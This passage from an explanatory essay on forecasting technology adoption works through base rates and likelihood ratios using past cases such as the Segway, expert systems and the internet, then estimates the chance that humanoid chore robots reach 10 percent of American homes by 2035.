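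The last row describes a product that engineers could build in many ways but that few people may want, or that a single law may block. Branwen accepts that some technologies have a bottleneck like this, and contrasts two proposed ways of producing highly optimized human genomes. Selecting embryos over many laboratory generations depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back, which probably has only one workable procedure. Building a genome from scratch could use any of several methods, so Branwen expects it to arrive first even though embryo selection has a head start.

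### Evidence that should move the estimate

Some evidence separates technologies that will succeed from those that will fail, and some appears equally often in both groups.

People who keep paying full price for a product show that it is worth more to them than it costs. Early use is much weaker evidence, because users may be curious, on a free trial, or buying at a price investors subsidize. The Segway's early riders loved it but had not paid for it, and eToys sold toys at a loss. Digital, by contrast, kept its expert system R1 running for years at its own expense.

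Falling unit cost matters because each cut brings in buyers who could not afford the product before. Branwen suggests asking how much the cost falls each time total production doubles. If it falls 5 percent per doubling, total production must grow more than 10,000-fold to halve the cost, compared with about ninefold if it falls 20 percent. Price is a poor substitute for cost because a company can cut its price by selling at a loss.

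Independent tests are stronger evidence than demonstrations because the promoter does not choose the task. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that most demonstrations showed robots trained for one task in one setting. They advise readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless someone has shown it doing so.

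A technology that needs new infrastructure or a new law depends on people who may have little to gain from it. Linden and Fenn's examples are smart cards, which were useless without card readers, and fuel cells, which needed a network to distribute the fuel. Such needs often delay a technology without stopping it, so they should push back its expected date more than they lower its estimated chance of eventual success.

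The speaker's confidence is usually the weakest evidence. If 95 of 100 founders who succeeded had been certain of success, and so had 90 of 100 who failed, an investor would learn almost nothing from a founder's certainty. A claim is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's own interest, as when Jobs told the Segway's executives that he disliked its design. A record of how the speaker's past predictions turned out also helps. If half of the things someone called certain came true, listeners should give the next such claim about a 50 percent chance.

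A forecaster can weigh evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The forecaster multiplies the odds by this ratio, not the probability. For the kitchen robot, a 20 percent chance of success means odds of 1 to 4. If buyers keep using it without a subsidy, which is three times as likely for a success as for a failure, the odds become 3 to 4. If it also needs a new safety law, which is half as likely for a success as for a failure, the odds become 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 27 percent.

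The same sum with 1,000 similar products, where the invented shares give ratios of 3 and 1/2:

| | Will succeed | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 200 | 800 |
| Those with unsubsidized repeat use (60% of successes, 20% of failures) | 120 | 160 |
| Those that also need a new law (30% of successes, 60% of failures) | 36 | 96 |

Of the 132 products left, 36 will succeed, which is again 27 percent.

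Multiplying this way works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A forecaster who read two articles about the same satisfied buyers and multiplied by 3 for each would count the same evidence twice and reach 53 percent, which is too high.

### Three old claims

The table below applies the procedure to the Segway in December 2001, expert systems in 1984 and the internet at the end of 1999. The starting figures for each claim come from two plausible classes and are rough guesses, because nobody had counted the cases.

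| Claim | Base rates from two classes | Combined likelihood ratio | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company will sell a million Segways by the end of 2011 | 5% and 25% | 0.375 | 2% to 11% | False |
| By the end of 1994, half of the 500 largest American companies will use expert systems for most of their specialists' routine decisions | 5% and 25% | 0.5 | 3% to 14% | False |
| By the end of 2009, 60 percent of American adults will use the internet | 50% and 85% | 3 | 75% to 94% | True |
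| eToys will outsell Toys "R" Us in 2009 | 5% and 15% | 0.5 | 3% to 8% | False |

For the Segway, the lower base rate comes from new kinds of personal vehicle, such as the Sinclair C5, a battery-powered tricycle that went out of production within months of its British launch in 1985. The higher one comes from products with backers as successful as Kleiner Perkins. The ratio is 1.5 for a working machine with published specifications, 1/2 for a price of $3,000 for something that would not replace the buyer's car, and 1/2 for the need for cities to allow it on sidewalks.

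For expert systems, the reference classes are earlier promises about AI and new methods of business computing. Digital's continued use of R1 has a likelihood ratio of 2. Two other facts each have a ratio of 1/2: John McDermott could not say how much any other program was saving its owner, and Digital's staff were finding R1 expensive to maintain. For the narrower claim that American companies would have at least 100 expert systems in routine use by 1990, a probability of perhaps 90 percent would have been reasonable in 1984. DuPont alone had that many by 1988.

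The internet had much better evidence behind it. Tens of millions of people were paying about $20 a month and renewing, and most of them connected over telephone lines they already had. The 85 percent figure comes from communication technologies that had already reached a third of homes, such as radio and television, and the 50 percent figure from technologies that had grown during an investment boom. eToys had no customers paying full price and no advantage that a competitor could not copy. Odlyzko's arithmetic about modems was enough to reject the claim that traffic would go on doubling every 100 days, without any reference class.

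These results look better than they should, because anyone who assigns the ratios today knows the outcomes. A careful optimist in December 2001 might have counted the enthusiasm of Jobs and Bezos as a ratio of 2 and, like Kamen, assumed that cities would cooperate. That person would have raised an initial estimate of 25 percent to 33 percent. The three episodes are also a biased sample, because they are famous for how they ended. A modest conclusion still holds. Even the optimist would have been far less confident than the Segway's backers, and would have seen that the company was building a factory for an outcome less likely than not.

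### Humanoid robots in homes by 2035

A claim whose outcome is still unknown is a fairer test. Several companies now sell or promise humanoid robots, which have a torso and two arms and move on legs or wheels. Some promoters expect these robots to become ordinary household goods. A version of that claim that could be checked is "By December 31, 2035, at least 10 percent of American households will have a humanoid robot that does chores at least once a week, according to a nationally representative survey." That would take about 14 million robots.

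Even the number of humanoid robots being shipped now is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*), and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. A Chinese engineering society put China's shipments alone above 40,000 (Wu, 2026, *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门*, National Business Daily). Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. For 2025, IDC counted about 18,000, while the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives about 7,000, which includes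 only commercial robots taller than 140 centimeters.

Very few of these robots do housework. Of the 2025 shipments, 37 percent went to entertainment and commercial performances and 25 percent to education and research, according to Wu, and a tiny share went to homes. In the first half of 2026, about 69 percent went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centers, down from 84 percent a year earlier. The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot guesses that only a few thousand humanoids are actually working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). In China, the company GigaAI has begun testing a first batch of 100 wheeled robots in homes (Shen and Du, 2026, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*).

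Prices look more promising. IDC's average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, although buyers switching to smaller models would also lower the average. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells its cheapest robot from $4,900 (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026, *What is a humanoid robot?*). The American company 1X offers its home robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month, but had no confirmed deliveries to customers by the end of November. At first, remote operators will control NEO for some tasks (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota*). Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would have a large market even at about $20,000. If so, reliability is a bigger obstacle than price.

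The best-known figure on robot reliability is misleading because it comes from a simulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that robots succeed at 12 percent of "real household tasks," and Wu contrasts this with 89.4 percent in simulation. But eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12 percent to BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of household activities that software robots perform in a virtual house. The Robot Learning Collective won the 2025 contest on these tasks by fully completing 12.4 percent of them.

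That figure is now out of date as well. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks instead of 50 and allowed less time for each, and the runner-up completed 41.2 percent, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). On the original 50 tasks, a system described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reached 41.4 percent. General-purpose AI models have started to help. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), members of the team that won in 2025 gave 14 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which met 64 percent of the goals on average, compared with 11 percent for their own trained model. Astra can be slow, though, and He and colleagues cite another system using it that needed more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation.

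A rise in the success rate from 12.4 to 41.2 percent multiplies the odds of success by about five. Another two years at that pace would bring the rate to about 94 percent in 2028. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores lately, so it would be a mistake to assume that progress will stop. It is less clear how well results from a virtual house apply to a real one with pets, wet floors and toys on the stairs. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that robots could fairly reliably fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes, but not cook, water plants or clean a kitchen.

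Experts with a stake in robotics disagree about when humanoid robots will reach homes. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the established robot industry, ruled out mass adoption in private households in the near and medium term. Qian Dongqi, the chairman of the robot vacuum maker Ecovacs, said that humanoids would enter homes within three years on an optimistic view and five on a pessimistic one. Neither defined their terms, so it is unclear whether household trials like the ones in China would count.

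Two reference classes seem reasonable. Home electronics might give a base rate of 20 percent. Even personal computers, one of the great successes in that class, were in only about 8 percent of American homes in 1984, seven years after the Apple II went on sale. Costly machines that need new safety rules before they can work among people might give a base rate of 5 percent. Falling prices have a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5, the gains on tests 2.5, the near absence of paying households 1/2, and unfinished safety standards 2/3. Multiplying these gives a combined ratio of 1.25, so the forecast runs from 6 to 24 percent.

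Shipment forecasts give a rough check on that range. In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* forecast shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030, and by September IDC had raised its forecast to 750,000. If shipments then doubled every year, the world would receive about 47 million robots from 2030 to 2035, and 30 percent of them would have to go to American homes. If shipments grew by half each year, the total would be about 16 million, and 90 percent of them would have to go to American homes. Chinese customers currently buy about 78 percent of these robots.

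Another way to judge the claim is to break it into steps. Robots become reliable at the main chores in unfamiliar homes by about 2031 (0.8). They then become cheap enough for an ordinary family (0.7), regulators and insurers accept them (0.7), and one household in ten has one by the end of 2035 (0.3). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 12 percent. The first is high because dozens of companies are trying several kinds of AI and, as Branwen argues, only one needs to succeed. The last is low because people take years to decide on a purchase this large, even when the robot is good.

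A forecaster might therefore put the chance at 12 percent by the end of 2035, 35 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050, which leaves a 40 percent chance of later or never. The question's wording matters as much as it did for video calls. If the threshold were 1 percent of households, the chance by 2035 might be about one half. It would be higher still if the question counted visits from a robot cleaning service, which a San Francisco company already sells (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*), since rentals did far more than sales to spread the use of scooters.

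The 2035 claim can be tested before then. Demand is the weakest part of the evidence, so a good early question is whether at least 100,000 American households will be paying for a humanoid robot by the end of 2028. Suppose the chance of a yes is 80 percent if the 2035 claim is going to come true and 20 percent if it is not. A yes would then raise the claim's probability from 12 percent to about 35 percent, and a no would lower it to about 3 percent.
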